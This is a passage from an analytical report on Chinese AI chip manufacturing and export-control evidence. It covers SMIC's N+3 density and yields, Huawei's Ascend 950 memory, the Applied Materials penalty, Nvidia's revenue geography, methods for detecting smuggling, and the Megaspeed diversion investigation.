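| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

A standard cell is the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. Its area is proportional to the gate spacing times the cell height, and density is proportional to the inverse of that area. The N+3 figure follows from the one for N6:

107.7 × (57 × 240) / (57 × 228) ≈ 113.4.

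This formula does not include the 32.5-nanometre wire spacing, which analysts call the minimum metal pitch. That spacing is tighter than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop processors, even though Intel's process is much more advanced. SMIC needs the finer wires to fit five into a cell where N6 has four.

"Improved 7-nanometre" seems the fairest short description of SMIC's N+3 process, though the label depends on the measure used. The finest wires alone would put N+3 ahead of Intel. Its density is 5% higher than that of TSMC's N6 but about 18% lower than that of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to match only with a future N+4. N+3 does worst on energy efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, although Apple's better designs account for part of that gap.

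SemiAnalysis based these figures on a handful of cross-sections and warns that the smallest dimensions are approximate. It also competes with TechInsights in selling teardowns. But each firm examined its own samples, and both concluded that N+3 is an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, so their findings are largely independent evidence for that conclusion.

SMIC reached this density without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which leading foundries use to print their finest patterns. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines and, for the tightest layers, quadruple patterning. The foundry prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two lines of film in place of each one. Repeating the process turns lines printed 128 nanometres apart into lines 32 nanometres apart. Every extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment between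 layers.

SemiAnalysis could tell from its cross-sections whether SMIC had used double or quadruple patterning, but not what wavelength of light it had used. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of lithography masks, which helps to show what kinds of machine SMIC needed. It still cannot show when SMIC bought the machines or who sold them.

### One working chip and a production line

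A phone on sale proves that SMIC can make some working chips. It is weak evidence of yield, the share of dies that work, or of how many wafers SMIC had to process, because TechInsights would find the same chip in the phone whatever the yield. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, so a standard wafer holds roughly 450 of them. To supply a million phones, SMIC needs about 3,200 wafers if 70% of the dies work and about 22,000 if only 10% do.

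Yield also falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects land on the wafer at random, the share of dies without defects is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. The defect rates in this table are invented because SMIC does not publish its actual rates.

| Die | Area | Defect-free at 0.1 per cm² | Defect-free at 0.5 per cm² |
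|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 mm² | 87% | 50% |
| Ascend 950 (each of two) | about 400 mm² | 67% | 14% |
| Ascend 910C (each of two) | about 665 mm² | 51% | 4% |

At the higher defect rate, SMIC's yields on the same production line would be tolerable for phone chips but very poor for AI chips. Actual yields may be better, because designers can make some faulty dies usable by including spare cores and switching off the broken ones.

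TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) made this argument in March, concluding that N+3 would not be viable for data centre chips because the process was new and the dies would be much larger than a phone's. This was a forecast rather than a measurement of yield, and Huawei launched a new data centre chip the same month.

### The Ascend 950 and its memory

The new chip was the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed for the stage when an AI model reads the user's input. A second version, the 950DT, has faster memory and was due in the last quarter of 2026. The research group Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the dies for both on N+3, and that Huawei chose two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, instead of the 910C's 665, to improve the yield. It estimates that Huawei will produce 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, TechInsights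 was too pessimistic about volume, though SMIC's yield could still be too low for a foundry with commercial customers to accept.

As of early December 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published a physical teardown of either version. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* describes a "trace-level teardown" in which SemiAnalysis recorded what each part of an early 950DT was doing while it ran a DeepSeek model. This tests how the chip behaves and does not identify its manufacturer. When Huawei announced its plans, Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not disclosed the foundry.

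The case for SMIC is therefore circumstantial. If Epoch AI has the die size right, the dies cannot come from Huawei's TSMC stockpile, because the stockpiled dies are much larger and have a different design. They must then come from SMIC, another Chinese foundry, or a foreign foundry supplying a new front company. SMIC is by far the most likely, but the 910C also seemed to be Chinese-made until TechInsights opened it and found otherwise.

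The Atlas 350, the first card with the 950PR chip, offers 1.56 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 112 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The chip's full specification is 2 quadrillion operations a second and 128 gigabytes. Huawei may be selling partly faulty chips with the bad sections switched off, which would fit a low yield, but companies also sell slower versions to save power or reach a lower price.

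Huawei says that it designed the memory in its 950 chips, and that HiBL 1.0, used in the 950PR, runs at 1.6 terabytes a second and HiZQ 2.0, used in the 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second. Press reports usually call both HBM. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the computing dies. It thinks the chip uses something closer to the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT makes in quantity. The older 910C, which used Korean HBM, had the same memory capacity as the 950PR and twice the speed. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei's change of memory is a sign of shortage at least as much as of progress.

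The 950DT needs HBM. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Chinese memory makers could supply enough for about 240,000 of these chips, and smugglers could supply enough for another 80,000. Both estimates come from a supply model, and no public teardown of a 950DT has shown who made its memory.

Reports differ on how much Huawei's next generation of chips will rely on its own memory. The Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a Huawei memory design listed in the advance programme of ISSCC 2027, a chip engineering conference. The design has a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as the current HBM4 standard, and Huawei's roadmap lists 288 gigabytes of the company's own memory for the coming Ascend 960. But *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and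 has asked some of them to find that memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of memory, now costs about $4,000 there, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

Both accounts could be true, since a conference paper can describe a design the company cannot yet make in volume. The customers' account is more relevant to what Huawei will ship, but it is weakly supported. The Information relied on smugglers, Huawei customers and others close to the supply chain, and TechRadar pointed out that The Information's report gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

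### What equipment makers' sales to China show

SMIC's machines come largely from American, Japanese and Dutch companies, which report their sales by country. Applied Materials, the largest American one, made 27% of its sales in China in fiscal 2023 and 37% in fiscal 2024, according to its annual reports. There are good lawful explanations for this jump, although it looks suspicious because it came just after the United States tightened its controls. Chinese companies were building many plants for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly don't cover, and anyone who expected stricter rules had a reason to order early. According to 3DTested, SMIC reached N+3 using equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

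Even sales to SMIC could be legal. The Commerce Department put the foundry on the Entity List in December 2020. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) explains that the listing then covered goods shipped from the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign-made goods in which controlled American content exceeded 25%. The maker of a $4 million foreign-made machine needed no American licence to sell it to SMIC if it contained $800,000 of such content (20%), but did need one if it contained $1.2 million (30%). BIS later extended its authority to some foreign machines that depend on American technology, so a sale that had been lawful could become unlawful.

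Applied Materials tried to use this boundary, but BIS alleged that the company had crossed it. BIS told the company in a September 2020 letter that it needed a licence to send certain items to SMIC. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the company then partly built ion implanters (machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts) in the United States and sent them with their remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary assembled and tested the machines and shipped them to SMIC. BIS counted 56 completed or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million.

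The company argued that the work in Korea made the machines foreign under "substantial transformation", a test from customs law, and relied heavily on the hours of labour there. BIS replied that export control law contains no such test. Production had begun in the United States and the Korean plant added little or nothing from elsewhere, so the machines were still American. Fenwick notes that BIS did not say how much foreign work would have been enough.

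BIS (2026) called its $252.5 million February settlement with Applied Materials its second-highest penalty ever. The company also accepted audits and a suspended export ban. The case never went to court, but the settlement includes an admission of the conduct, Supply Chain Dive reports. Applied Materials told Reuters that it was pleased to have settled and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own inquiries without action (Freifeld and Ward).

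This is firm evidence that SMIC obtained equipment in violation of the controls, but much weaker evidence about Huawei's chips. SMIC had the ion implanters before the Kirin 9000S came out, but the published accounts of the case do not connect them to SMIC's N+2 or N+3 processes, and foundries also use ion implanters to make older chips.

An outsider could not have spotted the shipments in the company's accounts either. They were worth $126 million, less than 1% of the nearly $15 billion of goods and services that Applied Materials sold to China in fiscal 2021 and 2022, the years that cover the violations. The public learned of the affair in 2023, when Reuters reported that the company was under criminal investigation. The company's own disclosures were informative because they mentioned grand jury subpoenas, not because they listed revenue by country.

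## What Nvidia's revenue by country and trade statistics show

Nobody could have detected the shipments to SMIC from Applied Materials' sales by country, but politicians and journalists have inferred a great deal from the same kind of table in Nvidia's accounts. They focused on Singapore, a city state of about six million people that by mid-2025 appeared to account for more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue.

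### Sales billed to Singapore

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 covers most of 2024. Until mid-2025, the company assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing address. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's fiscal 2025 annual report, and the last row comes from its report for the second quarter of fiscal 2026.

| Period | Billed to Singapore | Total revenue | Share |
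|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $2.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 8% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.8 billion | $60.9 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $23.7 billion | $130.5 billion | 18% |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | $10.2 billion | $46.7 billion | 22% |

Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore grew about tenfold, while its total revenue grew a little less than fivefold. But Nvidia reported that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of fiscal 2025 revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of the goods billed there must have gone elsewhere. Nvidia said this was because customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

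A single chip sale can be billed, shipped and used in different countries. Suppose an American cloud company buys chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, has Nvidia send them to a server factory in Taiwan, and installs the finished servers in Texas. A smuggler's front company in Singapore could also have its chips sent to Taiwan for assembly, then forward the servers to Shenzhen. Nvidia's table, which used billing addresses, would have put both sales under Singapore. Because so many large companies invoice through Singapore for ordinary tax and administrative reasons, the Singapore figure would have been large with or without smuggling, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of smuggling is close to 1.

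In April 2025 the House select committee on China demanded extensive records from Nvidia because it suspected restricted chips had reached DeepSeek through Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said the billing addresses often belonged to subsidiaries of its American customers.

Nvidia (2025) later reported that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the revenue from controlled data centre processors billed to Singapore in the six months to July 2025. This is a better answer than its earlier one about invoicing, but many of Nvidia's customers are server builders and distributors, and Nvidia warns that the end customer may be somewhere else. The 99% would include chips that an American server builder ordered through its Singapore office, even if it sold the servers to a front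 company.

### The change to customer headquarters

In its report for the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia (2025) began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately. The company said the new method better represented the geography of its revenue, and it recalculated earlier periods to match. Both versions cover the same sales, so comparing them shows roughly where the customers invoiced through Singapore were headquartered. This table compares them for fiscal 2025, with the new figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026).

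| | By billing address | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion | +$16.2 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| China and Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | +$7.9 billion |
| Singapore and all others | $31.6 billion | $4.4 billion | −$27.2 billion |

About 60% of the revenue that left the bottom row moved to the United States, which partly supports Nvidia's explanation, but 29% moved to China. These are net changes, so customers with Chinese headquarters must have bought at least $7.9 billion of Nvidia products through billing addresses outside China and Hong Kong, which is visible only in the new table.

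Much of this difference probably came from H20s sold lawfully before the US government restricted them. Nvidia (2026) also recalculated its figures for the first half of fiscal 2026. In the quarter to April 2025, Chinese-headquartered customers bought $4.1 billion more than Nvidia had billed to China. In the next quarter, after the restriction, the excess fell to $1.2 billion. The definition of a controlled processor behind Nvidia's 99% figure also excluded the H20, so the two sets of numbers do not contradict each other.

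Nvidia's reported revenue from China is still hard to interpret. It was $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, although Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data centre processors in China. Some of the $7.9 billion must have been for data centre equipment, because all of Nvidia's other products earned only $7.2 billion worldwide. But Nvidia assigns revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer. Sales to Lenovo, a Chinese company that builds servers for buyers around the world, would presumably count as Chinese even if the servers went to Germany. Sales of networking equipment and chips too slow to fall under the controls would count as well.

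Customers with Chinese headquarters bought $19.7 billion of Nvidia products in fiscal 2026. Licensed sales account for almost none of that. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports about $60 million of H20 revenue under the licences granted in August 2025, and none yet from the H200.

Taiwan now presents the same difficulty that Singapore did. Its companies build many of the world's AI servers, and they bought $42.3 billion of Nvidia products in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from these companies was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24% could be worth as much as $10 billion, and Nvidia does not identify those end customers in its accounts. Revenue attributed to Taiwan is also volatile. It rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion between the first two quarters of fiscal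 2027, while revenue attributed to the United States fell slightly, probably more because different companies placed the orders than because the chips went to different places.

Culper Research, a short seller (a firm that profits if a company's shares fall), alleges that more than 20% of Nvidia's processor revenue in fiscal 2026 was still driven by China, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia earned $162.4 billion from data centre processors that year, so China's alleged share would be at least $32.5 billion. Even if all of Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China came from these processors, another $12.8 billion would have had to come through companies headquartered elsewhere. That is possible, given how much Nvidia sells through intermediaries, but the revenue table provides no evidence for it. The phrase "driven by China" could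 also cover chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies rented lawfully. Nvidia says that it complies with US export controls.

### The Warren and Wyden letter

On 2 December 2026 Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Anews' *US senators press Nvidia CEO over Singapore sales reporting, China chip diversion* (2026), they asked whether Nvidia had changed its reporting to hide from investors the extent of its ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. They requested customer lists, final shipping destinations and federal tax filings by 14 December. According to Republic World's *US Senate Democrats Launch Probe Into NVIDIA's Financial Reporting*, they also asked whether the filings should have shown that revenue attributed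 to Singapore was earned elsewhere, including in China.

The senators' suspicion rests mainly on timing. US investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia had dropped the Singapore line by its report for October. But it still listed Singapore, at 22% of revenue, in its report for July, which it published after the request. It also had an innocent reason to drop the line, since it had spent months telling Congress and the press that they were misreading the figure. Either concealment or a wish to end the questions could explain the timing. IBTimes UK's *Elizabeth Warren Takes Aim at NVIDIA Chief* notes that the letter does not establish deliberate concealment or unlawful transactions.

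Nvidia's reported Singapore revenue would not have been a reliable guide to Megaspeed's purchases in any case. The company reportedly acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025. Records seen by Reuters include purchases from Aivres Systems, a US server supplier, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. If Nvidia billed Aivres in the United States for those chips, the sales counted as US revenue under both the old and new methods. Megaspeed says it complies with applicable laws.

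IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* reports Huang's answers to questions about the change at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. He said many technology companies place their billing and procurement in Singapore because of its tax treaties, and that the new method helped shareholders understand where Nvidia was shipping its chips. The second point is wrong by Nvidia's own account, because the company warns under the new table that the shipping location may differ from the headquarters.

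Senator Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, told Huang that the July 2025 filing showed Singapore generating 22% of revenue, and Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, also a Democrat, called that share significant. Huang replied, "It has never been 22 percent," but the share was 22% by billing address. His denial is more defensible if he meant the share of Nvidia's products that went to Singapore, and he told the senators that Nvidia does not ship much there. He also denied that the company had been dishonest to its shareholders.

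The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, made the most useful request. He asked for a complete accounting of Nvidia's revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia, and of the chips sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide it. Shipping destinations would be much better evidence than billing addresses or headquarters, though a first destination is often a server factory or a distributor's warehouse.

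### Comparing two countries' customs records

Customs authorities record where traders say their goods are going. Each international shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Economists call the two records mirror statistics, and a gap between them can be a sign of smuggling.

Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made the best-known use of this method in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). For each type of product, they compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. Hong Kong's exporters had little reason to lie, while importers in China could save tax by declaring less than they brought in. Fisman and Wei defined the evasion gap as

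log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China).

They tested whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes, rather than treating all of it as evasion, because customs records disagree for many innocent reasons. Each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger, so for a product taxed ten points more heavily, the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports was about a third higher. The gap was also larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that some importers were declaring heavily taxed goods as similar products with lower taxes.

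Trade between China and the United States shows why the size of a gap means little without such a test. In 2018 China recorded about $478 billion of exports to the United States, which recorded about $539 billion of imports from China. In 2024 the figures were about $525 billion and $439 billion. The gap (exports minus imports) therefore went from −$61 billion to +$86 billion. Heavy US tariffs imposed between those years gave importers a reason to under-declare. But US import statistics also largely left out duty-free parcels worth up to $800, which had become very popular, so the $147 billion swing is not a direct measure of evasion.

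AI chips pose a further problem because smugglers have a different incentive. The importers in Fisman and Wei's study wanted to deceive Chinese customs, whereas a chip smuggler mainly has to deceive the exporting country. The expected gap is therefore reversed, with China recording more imports than its partner recorded exports.

Suppose Taiwan exports $100 million of servers to Malaysia. China, like most countries, records imports by the country where the goods were made, so it would list these servers as Taiwanese even if they arrived from Malaysia. The amounts below are what each customs authority would record under the code for servers.

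| What happens in Malaysia | Malaysia's exports to China | China's imports of Taiwanese goods |
|---|---|---|
| The servers stay there | 0 | 0 |
| A dealer openly re-exports them | $100 million | $100 million |
| A smuggler exports them under a false label, and the Chinese importer declares them correctly | 0 | $100 million |
| A smuggler uses the same false label at both borders | 0 | 0 |
| Couriers carry them across without declaring them | 0 | 0 |

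Only the third case leaves a gap between Malaysia's exports and China's imports. In the last two, the records look as they would if the servers had never left Malaysia. The open re-export is legal for ordinary servers, but it produces a false alarm if the analyst compares China's records with Taiwan's, because China lists $100 million of Taiwanese servers that Taiwan recorded as going to Malaysia. Adding Singapore or Thailand to the route gives traders more chances to re-export the goods and leaves the analyst with more records to reconcile.

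Other innocent causes of gaps are common in this trade:

- Countries share customs codes only down to six digits. Code 8471.50 covers a server with eight H100s and an ordinary web server alike. Traders may also declare processors separately as integrated circuits, or circuit boards as computer parts, and two customs authorities can classify the same board differently.
- Exporters usually report the value of the goods as they leave, while importers add freight and insurance. This matters less for AI servers than for most goods because they are so expensive for their weight. A larger error can arise when a company moves servers between its own subsidiaries and has to choose a value for them.
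- A server that leaves Taiwan on 30 December may reach Malaysia in January and appear in a different year's statistics. The effect is largest when shipments are growing quickly, as they have been.
- Some countries leave goods in transit or in free-trade zones out of their import figures. In the United Nations trade database, Taiwan's trade appears under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", so an analyst who searches for Taiwan by name will not find it.

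The most serious obstacle is that the public trade statistics put controlled and uncontrolled processors under the same codes. To apply Fisman and Wei's method, an analyst would need to compare the gaps for the two kinds, or check whether the gap for controlled processors widened after October 2023. Because the codes are shared, growth in other server sales could hide a change in the controlled processors or be mistaken for one.

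Even one-sided totals can mislead. Suppose Malaysia's recorded server imports rose from $50 million a month to $1.75 billion. The increase could come from smuggling, or from the country going from almost no AI data centres to several large ones. The total would set a rough upper limit on how much declared hardware smugglers could have taken through Malaysia. To learn how much they actually took, investigators would need to know who received the servers and whether the servers are still there. Import records for a single customer, which became important in the Megaspeed case, are a better starting point because they name the buyer and often the product.

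### Share prices and illegal sales

Investors sometimes know things about a company that do not appear in its accounts. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010), Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara used this to look for illegal arms sales. They measured how weapons makers' share prices responded to events that suddenly raised or lowered the intensity of fighting in countries under arms embargoes. If a company obeys an embargo, worse fighting should leave its share price unchanged or lower it, because the fighting delays the return of legal sales. If the company is selling illegally, its share price should rise, because worse fighting brings it more business.

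There was no significant effect across all the companies together, but companies headquartered in countries with high corruption and little transparency in the arms trade showed a large positive reaction. This evidence is indirect because nobody observed a shipment, but an honest arms maker has no obvious reason to gain from a war in a country it cannot supply.

The method would probably fail for Nvidia. Suppose an event raises demand for smuggled chips by $2 billion a year. That is 0.9% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, so its shares should rise by about 0.9% if profits grow in proportion. If unrelated news typically moves the shares by 2% in a day, the rise would be invisible. To make the average effect twice its standard error, an analyst would need

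(2 × 2% / 0.93%)² ≈ 19

separate events of the same kind. There have not been 19 clean ones. New export rules usually change lawful sales at the same time, and those are worth much more to Nvidia. The company also reported supply constraints in 2026. When it can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand from smugglers mostly changes who gets the chips and adds little to revenue.

A small listed server builder would be a better subject. The same $2 billion would be 20% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, so one event might be enough to detect it. The ideal event would be a surprise crackdown on one smuggling route that did not change the rules for lawful sales. Shares in a company that depended on the route should fall, although shares in an honest competitor might also fall if investors expected investigations of the whole industry. Many of the resellers closest to the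 smuggling are private companies with no share price.

If investigators tested 200 honest companies at the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten would look suspicious by chance. DellaVigna and La Ferrara's strongest result came from comparing groups of companies. The equivalent here would be to compare server builders that sell heavily through Southeast Asian resellers with those that do not. A difference between the groups would help investigators decide where to look, but it would not be evidence against any one company.

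## Megaspeed: chips imported against chips found

The best-known attempt to use a single importer's customs records concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 on visits to the company's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, and prosecutors have not publicly charged it.

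### How Bloomberg and Nvidia counted

Bloomberg took its figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records supplied by the data vendor Big Trade Data, according to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The records run from 2023 to November 2025 and show at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about $34,000 a chip. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, the generation after the H100 and H200. Shipping Blackwells to China without a licence has never been legal.

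Importers declare servers and racks, so an analyst counting chips has to work out how many each machine holds. An ordinary AI server has eight and Nvidia's largest racks have 72. For example, ENTER.CO's *Megaspeed*, which itemises internal company records seen by Reuters, lists an order for 249 GB300 "modules" at $804 million. At $3.2 million each, they are probably racks, which together would hold about 17,900 chips. An analyst who took them for eight-chip servers would count only about 2,000.

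Nvidia's staff also catalogued servers and racks that Megaspeed owned, "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips in question), according to Bloomberg's report, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They inspected warehouses too, but MEXC reports that the totals there remained unconfirmed.

Nvidia had sold the chips it was counting, so it had an interest in the result. If that interest affected the count, it probably made Nvidia too generous to its customer, and the true gap is larger than 50,000.

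### What could account for the other 50,000

The gap between the two counts is much less certain than either count. If each count could be wrong by 10%, the gap could be anywhere from about 28,000 to 72,000 chips. The counts also need to refer to the same date, since someone visiting in September cannot find chips that arrive in November.

Some of the chips were probably waiting for installation. The number waiting is roughly the number that arrive each month multiplied by the months each one waits. If the 136,000 chips arrived evenly over the 18 months to November 2025, about 7,600 came each month, and a wait of six or seven months would explain the whole gap:

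7,600 × 6.6 ≈ 50,000.

That is a long time to leave about $1.7 billion of hardware idle, but Megaspeed does seem to have bought chips before its data centres were ready. It made a bulk purchase in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required permits for such exports from that date. An honest cloud company had as much reason to hurry as a smuggler, so the surge is weak evidence of diversion. Megaspeed's records also show an agreement in May 2025 for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, that is enough for 48,000 to 64,000 chips, so a delay at this site could have kept about 50,000 in storage.

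Other chips may have been at sites that Nvidia did not visit. For example, Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary agreed to buy parts for 85 Blackwell racks in Bangkok. The racks would hold about 6,100 chips, an eighth of the gap. Those chips would help explain the gap only if they had first passed through Malaysian or Indonesian customs.

The remaining chips could be in China. Epoch AI thinks the missing ones are mostly Blackwells, which were the most sought-after model on the Chinese black market. But Blackwells were also the last to arrive, so they were the most likely to still be in boxes. The counts may also conflict. Fewer than 68,000 of the imported chips were older models, so at least 18,000 of the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued should have been Blackwells. MEXC says the visitors saw few of them. If there were far fewer than 18,000, at least one of the counts is wrong or they cover different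 hardware.

A second round of visits would have been more informative than the first, because chips that were only in storage should be installed in a data centre within months, while diverted chips would still be missing. Neither Nvidia nor BIS appears to have published results from a second round. Epoch AI includes Megaspeed in its national estimate of smuggling but allows for the possibility that the company diverted nothing.

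### Purchases of $4.6 billion or $12 billion

Published totals for Megaspeed's business differ by a factor of more than six. In October 2025, the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced nearly $2 billion of purchases, using a different data vendor. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* reports the highest total, $13.3 billion, which is the sum of the contracts in the records Reuters saw. Journal du Net's *Ce que l'on sait de Megaspeed et sa fondatrice Alice Huang* gives two of the figures in between.

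| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | To October 2025 | Purchases traced by The New York Times |
| $4.6 billion | 2023 to November 2025 | Declared imports into Malaysia and Indonesia |
| $4.8 billion | June 2024 to February 2026 | Purchases by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, in trade records |
| $7.5 billion | Not given | Shipments to Chinese companies, according to two people who spoke to The Information |
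| Nearly $12 billion | March 2024 to June 2025 | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed reportedly acquired |
| $13.3 billion | 2024 and 2025 | 110 contract approvals in internal records |

Timing cannot explain the difference between $4.6 billion and nearly $12 billion, because the larger total stops five months earlier. Some of the hardware may have gone to countries whose customs records Bloomberg did not use. But *What is Megaspeed?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) summarises company filings that show assets of only $3 billion in 2024. To have received $12 billion of hardware by June 2025, Megaspeed would have needed to take in about $9 billion in six months, unless it had already passed machines on or kept them off its books.

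The larger figure more likely includes orders and commitments. The $13.3 billion certainly does, since it covers customer deposits, loans, amendments and data centre rent. A single rack could be counted in it three times, as Alibaba's deposit, a bank loan and Megaspeed's order to the manufacturer. The itemised purchases from Aivres, Speedmatrix's largest supplier, come to only about $2.5 billion.

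The $4.6 billion is therefore the best available minimum for what reached Southeast Asia. If Megaspeed did receive $12 billion of hardware, that would be about 355,000 chips at the same average price, and Nvidia would have found less than a quarter of them on its visits.

### Owners, customers and a building in Shanghai

Megaspeed began in 2015 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state shareholders. It took its present name in March 2023, when 7Road spun it off and Alice Huang took control through a company in the British Virgin Islands. That November she sold it to Swiftdata, a Singapore shell company only weeks old. Protos reports that Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale. Bloomberg says this happened four days after Megaspeed's "creation", which fits the company's filings only if "creation" means the change of owner. Nvidia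 may have begun its vetting earlier, but it approved a customer that had just been sold and had no revenue that year.

The filings also did not reliably show who ran the company. They show Alice Huang leaving as managing director in 2023, but American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Its report repeats the $4.6 billion figure from the press and does not provide an independent count.

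Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest known customer. It rents Nvidia chips at many of Megaspeed's sites. Thairath, a Thai newspaper, notes that US rules permitted this at the time. The internal records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for 615 computing systems. That is about $3.4 million per system, roughly what Megaspeed was paying for a GB300 rack. Alibaba seems to have been financing the hardware as well as renting it, which makes it less clear who the real buyer was. But the arrangement also gave Megaspeed a reason to keep the racks in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba could use them lawfully.

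The link to Shanghai is more suspicious. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of its largest data centre without naming the country. Bloomberg identified the building as the Yangtze River Delta Project in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Loan documents from two Chinese firms active there describe a GB300 rack, a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers. One of the firms, Shanghai Shuoyao, says it provides services to Megaspeed and that their cooperation is ordinary business. Megaspeed's former parent owns part of the other firm, Shanghai Kezhan, and the Chinese news outlet Caixin says Alice Huang controls the company that owns the rest.

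Shanghai Kezhan also received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis" but listed them under the code for servers, at $264,108 each. Megaspeed was paying about $244,000 for an H100 or H200 server, so the shipment probably contained about 42 falsely described AI servers.

This is strong evidence that restricted chips reached people connected with Megaspeed's founder, but much weaker evidence about the missing 50,000, because the shipment, the rack and the H200 servers add up to fewer than 1,000 chips. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made it, whereas Megaspeed's largest recorded purchases came from Aivres. Gigabyte would not say who bought the rack, but said it complies with the law. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed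 itself sent hardware to the site, and Megaspeed has not answered its questions about the project.

### From the first inquiry to the blacklist

The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The table adds Singapore's inquiry and the blacklisting.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
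| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore officials carry out an end-use check; Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| After the check | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| October 2025 | Singapore police say they are investigating Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

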